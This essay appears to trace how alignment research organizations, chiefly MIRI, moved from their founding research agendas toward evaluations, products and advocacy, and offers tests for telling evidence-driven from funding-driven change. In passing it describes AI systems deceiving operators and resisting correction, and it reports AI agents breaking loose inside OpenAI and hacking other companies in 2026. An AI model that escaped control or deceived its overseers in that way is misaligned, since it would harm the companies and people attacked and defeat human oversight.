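# How Alignment Research Organizations Founded to Fill a Gap Changed Course

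## Why alignment organizations are founded around a gap, and what it means to change course

AI alignment is research on how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend. Developers train modern systems on large amounts of data rather than writing out their behavior line by line, and nobody can yet reliably tell what a trained model will aim at in a new situation. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They argued that most other goals would give such a system reasons to gather resources, deceive its operators and resist correction. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has the more immediate aim of training machine learning models to be helpful and honest. Its researchers expect current methods to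 produce severe misalignment if developers scale them up far enough.

Alignment researchers work at AI companies, universities and small independent organizations. Founders of the independent organizations have often started from a gap, meaning a research direction they thought was important but few or no people were working on. An organization's founding agenda is the direction it said it was created to pursue. Several of these organizations have since moved most of their staff and money to other work, such as testing models for AI companies or campaigning for regulation.

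### Six organizations and their founding agendas

An outsider can judge such a change only if the founders put their agenda in writing and the organization later published enough to show what it tried and why it moved. Six organizations meet both conditions (the year is that of founding or public launch):

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2000): agent foundations, which is mathematical research on what goals, reasoning and decision-making are for an idealized agent.
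- Ought (2018): factored cognition, which means splitting a hard reasoning task into small pieces that people or models can each do with little context.
- Redwood Research (2021): applied alignment research, in which staff take theorists' ideas and try to make them work on real models.
- ARC (2021): theoretical research on training methods for which nobody can tell a plausible story of eventual failure. Its evaluations team is now a separate organization, METR.
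- Conjecture (2022): several untried lines of research at once, including new ways of thinking about language models, and interpretability, which is research that tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal computations.
- Apollo Research (2023): detecting deception in AI models, partly through interpretability and partly through tests of behavior.

MIRI fits this pattern least well, because its agenda dates from fourteen years after its founding. By MIRI's own account, its founders first wanted to speed up progress toward smarter-than-human AI, and turned to alignment within about three years. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has funded Ought and Apollo among others, says MIRI shifted to mainly technical research in 2013. The 2014 agenda is therefore the sensible starting point for judging later changes.

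Requiring a written record also favors organizations that publish a lot, and it misses groups that quietly closed or changed their work. Conjecture is a borderline case because its founders announced at launch that they would keep research private by default.

### Why start an organization for a neglected direction

Many people in this field choose problems with a rule of thumb from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, divides the rule into importance (how much better the world would be if someone solved the problem), tractability (how solvable it is) and neglectedness (how little work it gets). The value of a little extra work is roughly the product of the three.

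Neglectedness matters in this product because of diminishing returns. If progress grows with the logarithm of the number of researchers, every doubling of the workforce brings the same gain. When *n* people are already working, one more adds an amount proportional to about 1/*n*, so the 11th researcher contributes nearly 100 times as much as the 1,001st.

Soares and Fallenstein openly applied a test of this kind, limiting MIRI's agenda to problems that were tractable, uncrowded, specific to alignment and unsafe to leave to future AI systems. They left out program verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software does what it should. They considered it crucial, but an active community was already studying it.

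The arithmetic fails if returns do not diminish. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a pile of trash in a backyard, where each paid hour removes about the same amount however many people are already working. *Against neglectedness* raises a more serious objection for alignment by pointing to causes where work does little good until everything comes together at the end. Much alignment theory looks like this. Half of a proof that a system is safe protects nobody, and the first few researchers on such a problem may each achieve less than the fiftieth. A research direction can also be neglected because capable people judged it hopeless. From the outside, that looks the same as an oversight, and a founder may need several years of work to find out which it was.

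A founder who is sure of the direction could still pursue it inside an existing institution, such as a university. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that universities should, in principle, take up questions too speculative or too long-term for shareholders. But frontier AI research has moved to industry, which by 2024 produced 90 percent of notable models. Academic rewards are also a problem. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI research rewards high average benchmark scores and gives weak incentives to report negative results, while alignment needs people to look for the worst case and attack each other's findings.

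AI companies have the models and the money, but also a commercial interest in what their researchers study. Delaney and Guest (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, reviewed the published safety research of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and asked what incentive each company had to do more. They found three areas with few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives:

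- model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them
- multi-agent safety, which concerns risks from AI systems interacting with one another
- safety by design, which means building systems so that their construction itself gives grounds for trust

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) adds that companies may avoid studying or publishing anything that could hurt a product's sales or its treatment by regulators.

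The founders of Resolution, a nonprofit launched in June 2026 to combine alignment theory with automated research, make the same complaint about the present. They believe safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical, and that a researcher who joins a company to do something different will feel pulled toward its urgent work. They also want to be free to raise the alarm loudly if they find only obstacles. When they wrote this, they were hoping to raise $100–150 million, which gave them a strong incentive to describe the gap as wide.

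Some independent evidence points to crowding. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020–2025 and found that interpretability, red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72 percent of them. The count covers papers at academic venues, but alignment organizations often publish elsewhere. Conjecture, for example, chose an online forum as its main outlet. Broad categories can also hide gaps. Interpretability is the largest category, with 761 papers, yet Conjecture's founders believed that too little interpretability research would carry over to models with many billions of parameters.

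Another reason founders give, whatever their research direction, is that existing organizations cannot take in everyone who wants to do the work. In 2021 Redwood's staff estimated that very roughly 100 people were doing alignment research motivated by catastrophic risk, and guessed that another 30 to 100 would start if the right institutions existed. A founder of Apollo argued similarly in *There should be more AI safety orgs*, while granting that joining an existing organization is normally much smarter than starting one. *AI safety undervalues founders*, from November 2025, lists many agendas that could still absorb people. But Resolution's founders concede that experienced researchers are scarce and that their own recruiting may make it harder for others to start organizations.

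### What counts as a change of course

A change of course is any lasting move of staff and money away from the founding agenda, whether or not the move was wise. It is a pivot if the organization decides on the move and announces it, and agenda drift if the move happens gradually, through outside pressure or small steps, without a reasoned decision. An announcement does not prove that a change was a pivot, because leaders can present a change that had already happened as a decision. Determining whether evidence or pressure caused the change requires separate tests.

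Several of the six organizations said at the start that they might change course, so a change does not mean that the founders broke a promise. ARC's stated plan is to stay with theory until its researchers become more pessimistic about tractability or the organization grows enough to branch out. Conjecture called its agenda "still actively evolving". When Open Philanthropy made its first grant to Ought, in 2018, it counted the plan's flexibility in Ought's favor.

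An organization can change at four levels. Its mission is the outcome it exists to bring about. Its "theory of change", as people in the field call it, is the chain of events that should lead from its work to that outcome. Its research method is the work staff do from day to day. Its product or audience is what that work produces and who uses it.

An invented example shows how far an organization's work can move from its original mission. The Harrow Institute opens in 2021 to make sure that advanced AI tells people the truth. Its mathematicians try to prove which kinds of learning system will be honest. After two years the proofs cover only toy cases, so the staff begin running experiments on real models. The experiments produce a good test for false answers. A bank asks to use the test, the institute needs income, and by 2026 nearly everyone works on software for banks.

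| Level | Harrow in 2021 | Harrow in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Make sure advanced AI tells people the truth | The same sentence |
| Theory of how to achieve it | Developers will adopt honest designs once theorists can prove which designs are honest | Customers who catch false answers will press developers to fix them |
| Research method | Proofs about idealized learning systems | Statistical tests on commercial models |
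| Product or audience | Papers for a few dozen theorists | Monitoring software for banks |

Harrow's director can truthfully say that the mission never changed. But the institute was founded to address a shortage of people working on proofs, and that gap is open again. Mission statements are usually broad enough to cover almost any later project, so most evidence of a change of course is at the other three levels. In a real example, Ought's board sold the organization's intellectual property to a new company, Elicit, and transferred most of the staff there. Ought (2023) stated that Elicit would share Ought's mission.

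### Evaluations, governance, advocacy and products

Organizations that left their founding agenda have mostly moved into one or more of four kinds of work. One is evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or tends to do, often before its release. At Apollo Research, for example, one team tests models for abilities that a deceptive system would need. Another is governance, which involves designing the rules and institutions that control AI development and advising the governments that adopt them. It includes technical governance, which is research on the technical means of making rules and agreements work, such as ways to verify that a country is keeping to a treaty. MIRI's technical governance team has drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence.

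Advocacy means persuading the public and lawmakers to act. Alfour (2026), a co-founder of Conjecture, describes in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* how ControlAI, a campaign group, reaches the public through advertisements and politicians through unsolicited emails. In a little over a year, its staff briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them backed its campaign on superintelligence and binding regulation. Product work means building something that customers will use and pay for, then selling and maintaining it. Elicit's software, for example, finds research papers and extracts their key information. By the time of Elicit's 2023 fundraising, more than 200,000 researchers used it every month.

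These categories overlap. A company can sell evaluations, and campaigners can use test results as evidence. Technical governance is still research, even though it aims to make rules enforceable rather than to align a model.

### Legal forms and money

Most of these organizations began as nonprofits, which have no owners to receive profits. In the United States the usual form is the 501(c)(3), named after a section of the tax code. ProPublica's *Ought Inc*, an entry in a database of nonprofit tax filings, lists the permitted purposes, including scientific and educational ones, and notes that donations are tax-deductible. Getting this status takes time, so a new project may first work under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that legally houses it and handles its money. Apollo, though based in London, launched under the American charity Rethink Priorities and so had 501(c)(3) status from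 the start.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter also requires its directors to weigh a stated public purpose. Unlike a nonprofit, it can sell shares to investors. Elicit became a PBC when it left Ought as a spin-out, a new legal entity formed from a team or product inside an existing organization. In its 2023 funding request, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, Apollo Research said it planned to become a PBC within a year in order to grow faster and draw on more sources of money.

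The money comes mainly as philanthropic grants or venture investment. A grant is a gift for a purpose and gives the funder no share of the organization. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* shows the usual terms. The $525,000 grant was for general support, so Ought's leaders could spend it as they saw fit. Together with a second donor's gift, it was meant to last one to three years. The funder planned a yearly phone call to ask about hiring, research progress and any significant changes of plan. Further funding would depend mostly on whether the research impressed the funder and its advisers. Open Philanthropy's first grant to Apollo, recorded in *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, was $1,535,480.

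Conjecture sought money from the beginning from venture investors, who buy shares in a young company and hope that their value will rise. Its founders reasoned that a for-profit company with products could grow quickly and appeal to enough investors to choose the ones who supported its mission. They also kept complete control of the company, so investors could not outvote them. But a company that has promised to pay for its research with products still has to spend part of its staff's time building them.

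## How to tell whether evidence or pressure caused a change

Suppose a company founded to pay for alignment research with products is, four years later, working almost entirely on products. Its founders may have concluded that the research was not working, or they may have needed the income. An outsider sees the same people building the same software either way, and so needs signs that are common in one case and rare in the other to tell the two apart.

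### Five rival explanations

| Explanation | What an outsider should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| The research failed or came to look less tractable | Disappointing results before the change, and new work that serves the same mission by another route |
| The outside world changed: powerful AI seemed closer, or governments became willing to act | Several organizations moving at about the same time, including well-funded ones, and leaders who call the old research too slow rather than wrong |
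| Funders would not pay | A refused or expired grant shortly before the change, and new work with a ready payer |
| The organization could not hire or keep the right staff | Long vacancies and departures before the change, with money still in the bank |
| The founders' tastes changed | No new result and no financial trouble, and colleagues who still believe in the old agenda |

A change is evidence-driven if the leaders made it mainly because of something they learned about their research or the world, and pressure-driven if they made it mainly because they had trouble getting money or staff. A third possible cause is a change in the founders' tastes, which is easy to overlook because it leaves few traces.

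The effect of outside events is hard to separate from the effect of pressure, because funders and researchers follow the same news. When governments start to worry about dangerous AI models, testing those models becomes more useful and better paid at the same time.

### What research on organizations says about pressure

Sociologists have argued for more than a century that organizations drift from their goals without anyone deciding to abandon them. In *Political Parties*, written around 1910, Michels argued that ten thousand party members cannot run a party by meeting and talking, so they delegate the work to paid officials. The officials gain knowledge that the members lack, hold on to their posts and grow cautious, until even a revolutionary party becomes conservative.

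Most of Michels's evidence came from the German Social Democrats, whose party he belonged to from 1902 to 1907. For example, he gave figures for a Berlin school that trained people for party and trade union posts. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the movement, 49 got such a job straight after the course, and 40 had to go back to manual labor. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) accepts that large parties at least tend to come under the control of their professional staff. But evidence mainly from one party is weak support for the universal law Michels claimed, and a small research organization has no mass membership to lose control. His argument still applies to such an organization in one respect, which is that people whose salaries depend on it have a reason to keep it going after its first purpose has stopped making sense.

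Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, described a related process called the displacement of goals. A bureaucracy needs reliable officials, so it trains them to feel strongly about its rules. Following the rules then becomes an end in itself, even where it defeats their purpose. Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. American officials refused him citizenship papers because the expedition, which sailed under the American flag, had interrupted his five years of continuous residence in the United States.

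Merton relied on illustrations like this one and offered no systematic data. His argument mostly predicts that research groups will change too little, because people who have spent years mastering a method will keep using it after it stops serving the goal. An organization that never changes course may therefore respond to evidence no better than one that changes for money.

Goal succession occurs when an organization replaces a goal it has reached, or can no longer pursue, with a new one. The classic case is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which President Franklin Roosevelt created in 1938 to fight polio. Sills (1957) studied the foundation in *The volunteers, means and ends in a national organization*, just as a vaccine was making its original purpose obsolete. Baghdady and Maddock (2008) describe how the foundation's leaders chose what to do next in *Marching to a Different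 Mission*.

Planning began well before the vaccine was ready. Melvin Glasser, an aide, commissioned opinion surveys from Gallup and from the Columbia University research bureau that produced Sills's study. He then wrote 28 criteria for a new cause and, like the founders of alignment organizations, looked for problems that others were neglecting. But some criteria reflected the foundation's own needs. The new disease had to threaten people of every region and class, because the foundation depended on small gifts from millions of donors. Its leaders rejected the problems of old age partly because they expected local chapters to have no interest in them.

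In 1958 the foundation, which later became the March of Dimes, announced a broad program that included arthritis and birth defects. Donations had been falling since the vaccine's success in 1955, and they kept falling until 1965, when the foundation narrowed its work to birth defects. The new program cannot have started the decline, which began three years before the announcement, though Baghdady and Maddock think the program's vagueness made the decline worse.

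None of the six alignment organizations has solved the problem it was founded to work on, so the parallel is loose. The case still suggests looking at how leaders chose the new direction. If they mostly considered what existing staff could do and existing donors would support, concern for the organization's survival probably influenced the choice.

Resource dependence is the theory most often applied to nonprofits and money. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set it out in a 1978 book, arguing that whoever controls something an organization needs gains influence over what it does. According to Tremblay Boire (2014), a dependent organization is subject to the stronger party's preferences and should look for other providers. Its exposure depends on how many funders it has and how evenly its income is spread among them. *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises* uses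 the same theory to argue that heavy dependence on one provider can pull a socially minded business away from its purpose, but the paper is conceptual, not empirical.

The data give the theory less support. Among 155 nonprofits in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area in the 1980s and early 1990s, the missions of the organizations they worked with predicted how their mission statements would change over the next four years, but reliance on donations and the share of government money did not. Many of these nonprofits were health and welfare charities, with steadier work than a young research group, so the result does not rule out financial pressure in alignment research. It suggests that organizations pick up new goals from the groups around them, which matters in a field this small. *The Influence of Organizational Characteristics, Environmental Factors and Changes On Nonprofit Missions*, a conference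 paper, criticizes earlier studies because they often considered only the tension between funding and mission, or covered few organizations or short periods.

More recent writers use the term "mission drift". Grimes, Williams and Zhao, in *Anchors Aweigh* (2019), define it as a break that outsiders perceive between an organization's public image and its actions. Their most useful proposal concerns how much money leaders are free to spend as they like:

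- With very little, leaders have to satisfy whoever pays, and may change the core of their work to do so.
- With about as much as they need, leaders tend to keep the core and adjust minor things.
- With a great deal, leaders can afford pet projects and undisciplined experiments, and the core is at risk again.

Their example of too much money is America Online, whose chief executive used its record share price to buy Time Warner for $165 billion. Such examples illustrate the proposal but don't test it. If the proposal is right, a large new grant should raise as much suspicion as the loss of one.

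In their published reply, *Anchors Aweigh?*, Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020) accept that both very low and very high discretion over money can lead to core changes. But they object to the definition of drift, which they say fails to distinguish it from deliberate strategy. Earlier researchers had treated drift as slow, unintended and often visible only in retrospect, which is close to what agenda drift means. They also note that most organizations pursue several goals at once, so one audience may see drift where another sees the organization pursuing its mission.

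### Six tests an outsider can apply

The rival explanations and the research on pressure suggest six questions that outsiders can often answer from dated public records.

1. **Did the organization write down a failure criterion beforehand?** An example would be a promise to stop if a method had not worked on a real model by a certain date. Leaders cannot easily adjust such a criterion afterward, so a change that follows it is probably evidence-driven. Few research groups write one, and its absence reveals little.

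2. **Did a published result precede the change?** A negative result counts for more if it appeared before the decision. By the time leaders write a retrospective, they have a choice to defend. Organizations that keep their research private cannot easily pass this test, even if they had excellent reasons.

3. **How close was the change to a gain or loss of money?** Grant databases and tax filings give dates and amounts. A change that came two years before a grant ran out is harder to blame on funding than one that came a month after.

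4. **Does the new work earn more than the old?** Almost any pressured organization will move toward work that someone will pay for. But useful work also tends to attract money, so a paying destination is only moderate evidence of pressure. A move toward work that is harder to fund is strong evidence against financial pressure.

5. **Who left, and what did they do next?** If researchers leave and carry on the founding agenda elsewhere, the evidence did not persuade the people who knew it best. If they drop it as well, it probably did look unpromising from the inside. Departures before the change may have caused it, while later ones are more likely a result.

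6. **Did comparable groups with other funding draw the same conclusion?** If they did, one funder's preferences cannot be the whole explanation. Groups that meet every week may still be copying one another, so agreement counts for more between groups with little contact.

It also helps to compare groups that suffer the same shock but respond differently. *Serve or Conserve*, a study of nonprofits in the Great Recession, argues that internal planning, routines and missions influenced how each organization experienced and reacted to changes around it. If two alignment groups lose the same funder and only one abandons its agenda, the lost funding alone cannot explain the difference.

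### A worked example with invented numbers

The invented Harrow Institute is an example of how to combine these signs. Its proofs had covered only toy cases, and a bank was willing to pay for the new work. Suppose it had also just lost a large grant.

Suppose also that an observer initially considers evidence and pressure equally likely to have caused the change, and knows how often each sign appears in each case. The frequencies below are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

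| Sign | Seen in evidence-driven changes | Seen in pressure-driven changes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative result before the change | 60% | 20% | 3.00 |
| Recent loss of funding | 30% | 60% | 0.50 |
| New work that pays | 30% | 70% | 0.43 |

By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the starting odds by each ratio in turn:

1 × 3.00 × 0.50 × 0.43 ≈ 0.64

Odds of 0.64 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 39 percent (0.64 / 1.64) that evidence caused the change. The negative result alone would have raised the probability from 50 to 75 percent. The lost grant lowers it to 60 percent, and the paying customer lowers it to 39 percent.

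The multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent within each kind of change, meaning that one sign does not make another more likely. In practice, an organization that has just lost a grant will look for paying work whatever it thinks of its old research, so the original calculation counted much of the same financial trouble twice. Suppose that among organizations that lost funding, 60 percent of the evidence-driven ones and 90 percent of the pressure-driven ones moved to paying work. The ratio for paying work is then 0.60 / 0.90, or 0.67, instead of 0.43. The product rises to 1.00, and the probability returns to its starting value of 50 percent.

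Under terms like those of Open Philanthropy's first grant to Ought, an organization can lose its next grant because of a disappointing research result. An observer who records that loss as a sign of pressure would miss that the funder was responding to evidence.

The calculation also assumes that each change has one main cause. At Harrow, the researchers might have tried for two more years if the grant had continued, and might have found another donor if the proofs had gone well. In that case the change required both the weak results and the lost grant, and a probability of 39 percent does not measure how much either contributed. It is more useful to ask separately whether the organization would have changed course with the same results and secure funding, and whether it would have done so with better results and the same loss of money.

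### How far to trust the reasons leaders give

The fullest account of a change of course usually comes from the people who decided on it. They know things outsiders can't reconstruct, such as which experiments failed and were never written up. But they also need to keep donors, staff and recruits, nearly all of whom would rather hear about a change of mind than a shortage of cash. Michels noticed that party leaders fighting for their positions appealed to "loftier motives", such as the need to protect the party's theoretical standards. Grimes and colleagues argue that outsiders judge a change more kindly when it looks intentional, and that public announcements help by presenting it as building on earlier work. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues expect outsiders to judge an intentional change more harshly, because a deliberate break with the past is more visible. If Grimes and colleagues are right,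 leaders have a reason to describe agenda drift as a pivot.

People who have moved to new work and enjoy it may sincerely remember their doubts about the old work as stronger than they were.

Basil O'Connor, the polio foundation's president, was worried about the organization's future before he had survey findings to justify keeping it open. Over lunch with Glasser in 1951, he compared himself to the head of General Motors learning that his automobile was about to become obsolete. About three years later, after surveys had shown strong support for the foundation, he said that closing an organization with so much experience and popularity would be "a criminal disservice to the American people". Baghdady and Maddock report both remarks, and both may have been sincere.

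A statement deserves more weight when the speaker could lose something by making it to that audience. If a director tells donors that the institute took a contract because it was running out of money, donors may think less of the institute, so the director had little reason to invent the story. The same statement would be much weaker evidence if made to investors, because they like to see paying customers.

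An admission that research failed is harder to assess. It can hurt a researcher's reputation, and others can easily check it if it names the method and the experiment. But alignment researchers often admire people who admit mistakes, and "the problem turned out to be too hard" is less embarrassing than "nobody would fund us". The admission is most convincing if leaders made it while they still had the money and staff to continue, because they then had no financial failure to hide.

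## MIRI: from the mathematics of agents to a campaign to halt AI development

In December 2020 MIRI's leaders wrote that their largest research program had mostly failed, although they still had the money and staff to continue it. In 2023 they began moving the organization toward policy and public communication. In 2025 two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published a bestselling book arguing that the world must stop the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000, and Soares was its executive director in 2020 and is now its president.

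### Logical uncertainty, a problem from the founding agenda

MIRI's 2014 agent foundations agenda dealt with cases in which the usual mathematics of rational choice fails. That mathematics treats an agent as separate from its environment and unaffected by what happens there. But an AI system is part of the world it reasons about, much smaller than that world, and perhaps able to rewrite its own program. MIRI calls the study of such reasoners embedded agency, and *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) lists it among MIRI's main research priorities since the agenda appeared.

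One of the problems is logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. For example, if a particular digit of pi is too far along for anyone to compute, the sensible probability that it is a 7 is one in ten. But ordinary probability theory assigns a probability of 1 to every statement that follows from the axioms and 0 to every statement that contradicts them. The digit follows from the definition of pi, so a reasoner who obeys the theory must already know it. This matters for AI because what a program will do is also a mathematical fact, often one that takes too long to compute, so a system deciding whether to trust a rewritten version of itself faces the same problem.

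In 2016 MIRI researchers published an answer called logical induction, which works like a betting market. Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 on various statements, and each price is the probability it assigns to that statement. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. Traders, which are reasonably fast computer programs, look for wrong prices. The reasoner passes the test if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

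Suppose the market keeps charging 30 cents for the statement that the next digit in a long series is a 7. A trader who sells one share at every step collects $0.30 each time and pays out $1 about one time in ten, so the average gain is

0.30 − 0.10 × 1 = $0.20 per share.

That profit grows without limit over enough steps, so a reasoner that passes the test must move its price toward 10 cents. If a trader discovers a fast way to predict the digits, the prices must come to reflect that pattern too.

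The researchers proved that such a reasoner can exist, but their program is far too slow to use. Soares wrote that the theory had no practical relevance for people building AI and was never meant to have any. Its purpose was what he called deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a topic without talking nonsense. The work provided a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could have written down a few years earlier. He hoped that enough steps like this would let future AI developers see the alignment problem clearly. He also admitted that, for now, people had to judge the progress mostly through abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. This makes such research unusually hard to evaluate, even when all of it is public.

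### A second program, mostly unpublished

In 2017 MIRI added a second research program that involved far more programming than its agent foundations work, which continued. The year before, a fundraiser had ended $160,000 short of its target, and MIRI had called itself "fairly funding-constrained". By late 2018, according to Soares, MIRI was doing well enough financially to pursue new directions in addition to the old ones.

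The most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent, the method developers use to train nearly all modern AI. Gradient descent changes a model's internal numbers a little at a time so that its errors shrink. The resulting model works, but nobody designed or fully understands its inner workings. MIRI's researchers wanted an equally general method that would produce systems people could understand and direct. They wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Soares thought the new program could grow faster than agent foundations because good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute, whereas the older work needed a rare kind of mathematician.

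MIRI's hiring went fairly well. It aimed to add about ten research staff in two years. MIRI (2019) told donors that by December 2019 it had added eight, and that a ninth would start in February, so a shortage of recruits doesn't explain what happened next.

MIRI also decided to keep most new results private unless someone made a specific case for releasing them. Soares argued that ideas about how to build AI that people can direct might also help others build more powerful AI. He added that researchers reported thinking more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private, and that writing up half-formed ideas took time. He expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks, since MIRI would find it harder to attract researchers and donors and would get less outside feedback.

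In that same 2018 post, Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to end soon. A year later, MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares called the project he had been most excited about a failure, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope for it to keep it as their main focus. Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue parts of the work, and others moved to new experiments. Soares's verdict did not cover agent foundations, and MIRI was still publishing in that area. MIRI considered its most interesting public work of 2020 to be a new framework for describing agents and another for reasoning when every hypothesis considered may be false.

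Outsiders could not check the verdict because MIRI released neither the technical details nor the failed experiments. Soares was unsure whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, the theory behind it was wrong, or the problem was too hard, and nobody else could work out which. The answer would matter to other groups. Poor execution would leave the idea worth a second try, and a flawed theory would rule out only this approach. If the problem was too hard, similar projects elsewhere would be in trouble as well.

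Secrecy may also have contributed to the failure. Abram Demski, one of the agent foundations researchers, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that private research lacks the feedback public research gets, and that this probably slows it down significantly. He added that he had never been clear what would happen if MIRI's secret work did produce something good enough. This is one person's impression, written soon after he lost his job there.

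The timing makes the admission more believable. By December 2020 MIRI had received about $6.4 million in gifts that year, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, and it put off its usual winter fundraiser until it had firmer plans. If its leaders had been using a research failure to cover up a lack of money, they would hardly have delayed the fundraiser.

### The move to policy and communication

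For the next two years MIRI looked for a better plan and did not find one. It supported both of its old research programs on a smaller scale, while senior staff debated other alignment researchers in writing. A MIRI employee, answering donors' questions below MIRI's fundraising post (2025), recalled a large research push in 2020 and 2021 on one speculative idea. He still thought it had been the right bet, though it produced essentially nothing. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that Yudkowsky announced a new strategy of "death with dignity" on April 1, 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke. MIRI's newsletter stopped that July and resumed in April 2024.

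OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Some of MIRI's staff had not expected the models to be this good, and they became more pessimistic about how much time was left. But the public and politicians began to take the danger seriously. Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive in 2023, attended a US Senate forum on AI that the majority leader opened by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday.

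In January 2024 Bourgon announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI (2024) attributed this to growing pessimism about solving alignment in time and relatively more hope that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. This was a pivot, although the work had begun to shift before the announcement. It reversed the position Soares had taken in 2018, when he argued that most people worried about advanced AI were already doing some form of outreach and that MIRI was better suited to working directly on the technical problem.

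### The argument for a halt

The reasoning behind the 2024 strategy has four steps:

1. Alignment research is going too slowly to succeed before someone builds smarter-than-human AI.
2. Researchers therefore need much more time.
3. Governments have to provide that time by agreeing to stop the race.
4. The reaction since ChatGPT makes such an agreement less hopeless than it used to be.

MIRI's leaders thought the campaign was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan they knew of was even less likely to. To refute this view, a critic has to show that some other use of MIRI's staff and money had better odds, not just that governments will probably refuse.

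In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that human-level AI was nine years away. A year later, MIRI staff wrote in *The Problem* (2024) that they could not comfortably rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. Timelines this short make a slow theoretical program look unpromising even if it is on the right track.

One reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy update replied that hard problems often look hopeless until somebody suddenly makes progress, so we can't infer much about the years ahead from today's confusion. The reader also suspected MIRI of assuming that its framing of the problem was correct and then concluding that further effort was doomed. Both points are fair. They show that a breakthrough is possible, but a researcher with a deadline also needs some reason to expect one in time.

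Other critics thought that alignment was turning out to be easier than MIRI had predicted. In the discussion of MIRI's communications strategy, one observed that chatbots mostly do what their users want, whereas MIRI's older thought experiments were about obedient machines that carry out wishes disastrously. Another complained that MIRI rarely made new predictions that anyone could test before the catastrophe. Yudkowsky answers that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. But a third participant pointed out that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also say where it will be next month. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a similar complaint about the 2025 book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They work at Mechanize, an AI company, and have an interest in AI development continuing.

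Events in 2026 have helped MIRI's side of this dispute. In an anniversary post about the book, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) described AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's alignment lead admitted the company had no clear solution for aligning superintelligent systems. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher outside MIRI, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. None of this proves MIRI's forecast of extinction, but it is now hard to argue that ordinary training has solved the problem.

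The best remaining argument for technical work is that AI may soon do much of it. When the agent foundations team left MIRI in 2024, one supporter of the team argued that its research should be ready for a period of AI-assisted progress. That was speculative then, but an internal OpenAI model has since disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry without human help, a result MIRI covered in a memo. However, an AI mathematician is most useful once someone has stated the problem exactly, and Soares wrote in 2018 that nobody yet knew how to do that for alignment.

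Several readers of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter asked why MIRI, which wanted a pause, would part with researchers who could make use of it. One reader suggested judging any plan by the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of useful research during it. By that measure, if losing researchers cuts the rate by a tenth, the pause must last about 11 percent longer to compensate (1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11).

A MIRI employee answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and would consider more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope for agent foundations. Yudkowsky and Soares also oppose such work because they think people at their present level of intelligence should not attempt alignment at all, and should first find ways to make humans smarter. Dropping agent foundations is consistent with wanting a pause if one accepts that view, but otherwise this part of the argument is weak,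 because a halt only postpones the danger if no research is done during it.

In its May communications strategy, MIRI (2024) set the goal of persuading major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and said that nothing less would prevent disaster. More modestly, it asked governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects if they later decide to. One critic in the same discussion put the chance of AI-caused extinction this century below 20 percent, while some at MIRI put it above 80 percent. The critic also expected AI to be very good for people alive today, and on that view a worldwide shutdown could do more harm than good.

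One MIRI staff member dissented for a different reason, and thought that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and that technical work on safety standards would influence companies and regulators more than public campaigning in the next few years. By November 2026, some people who shared MIRI's sense of urgency no longer expected governments to act fast enough. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) recommended pressing the AI companies to slow or pause within six to twelve months without government involvement, along with lobbying in California. It also recommended that some people keep working on alignment in case those efforts failed.

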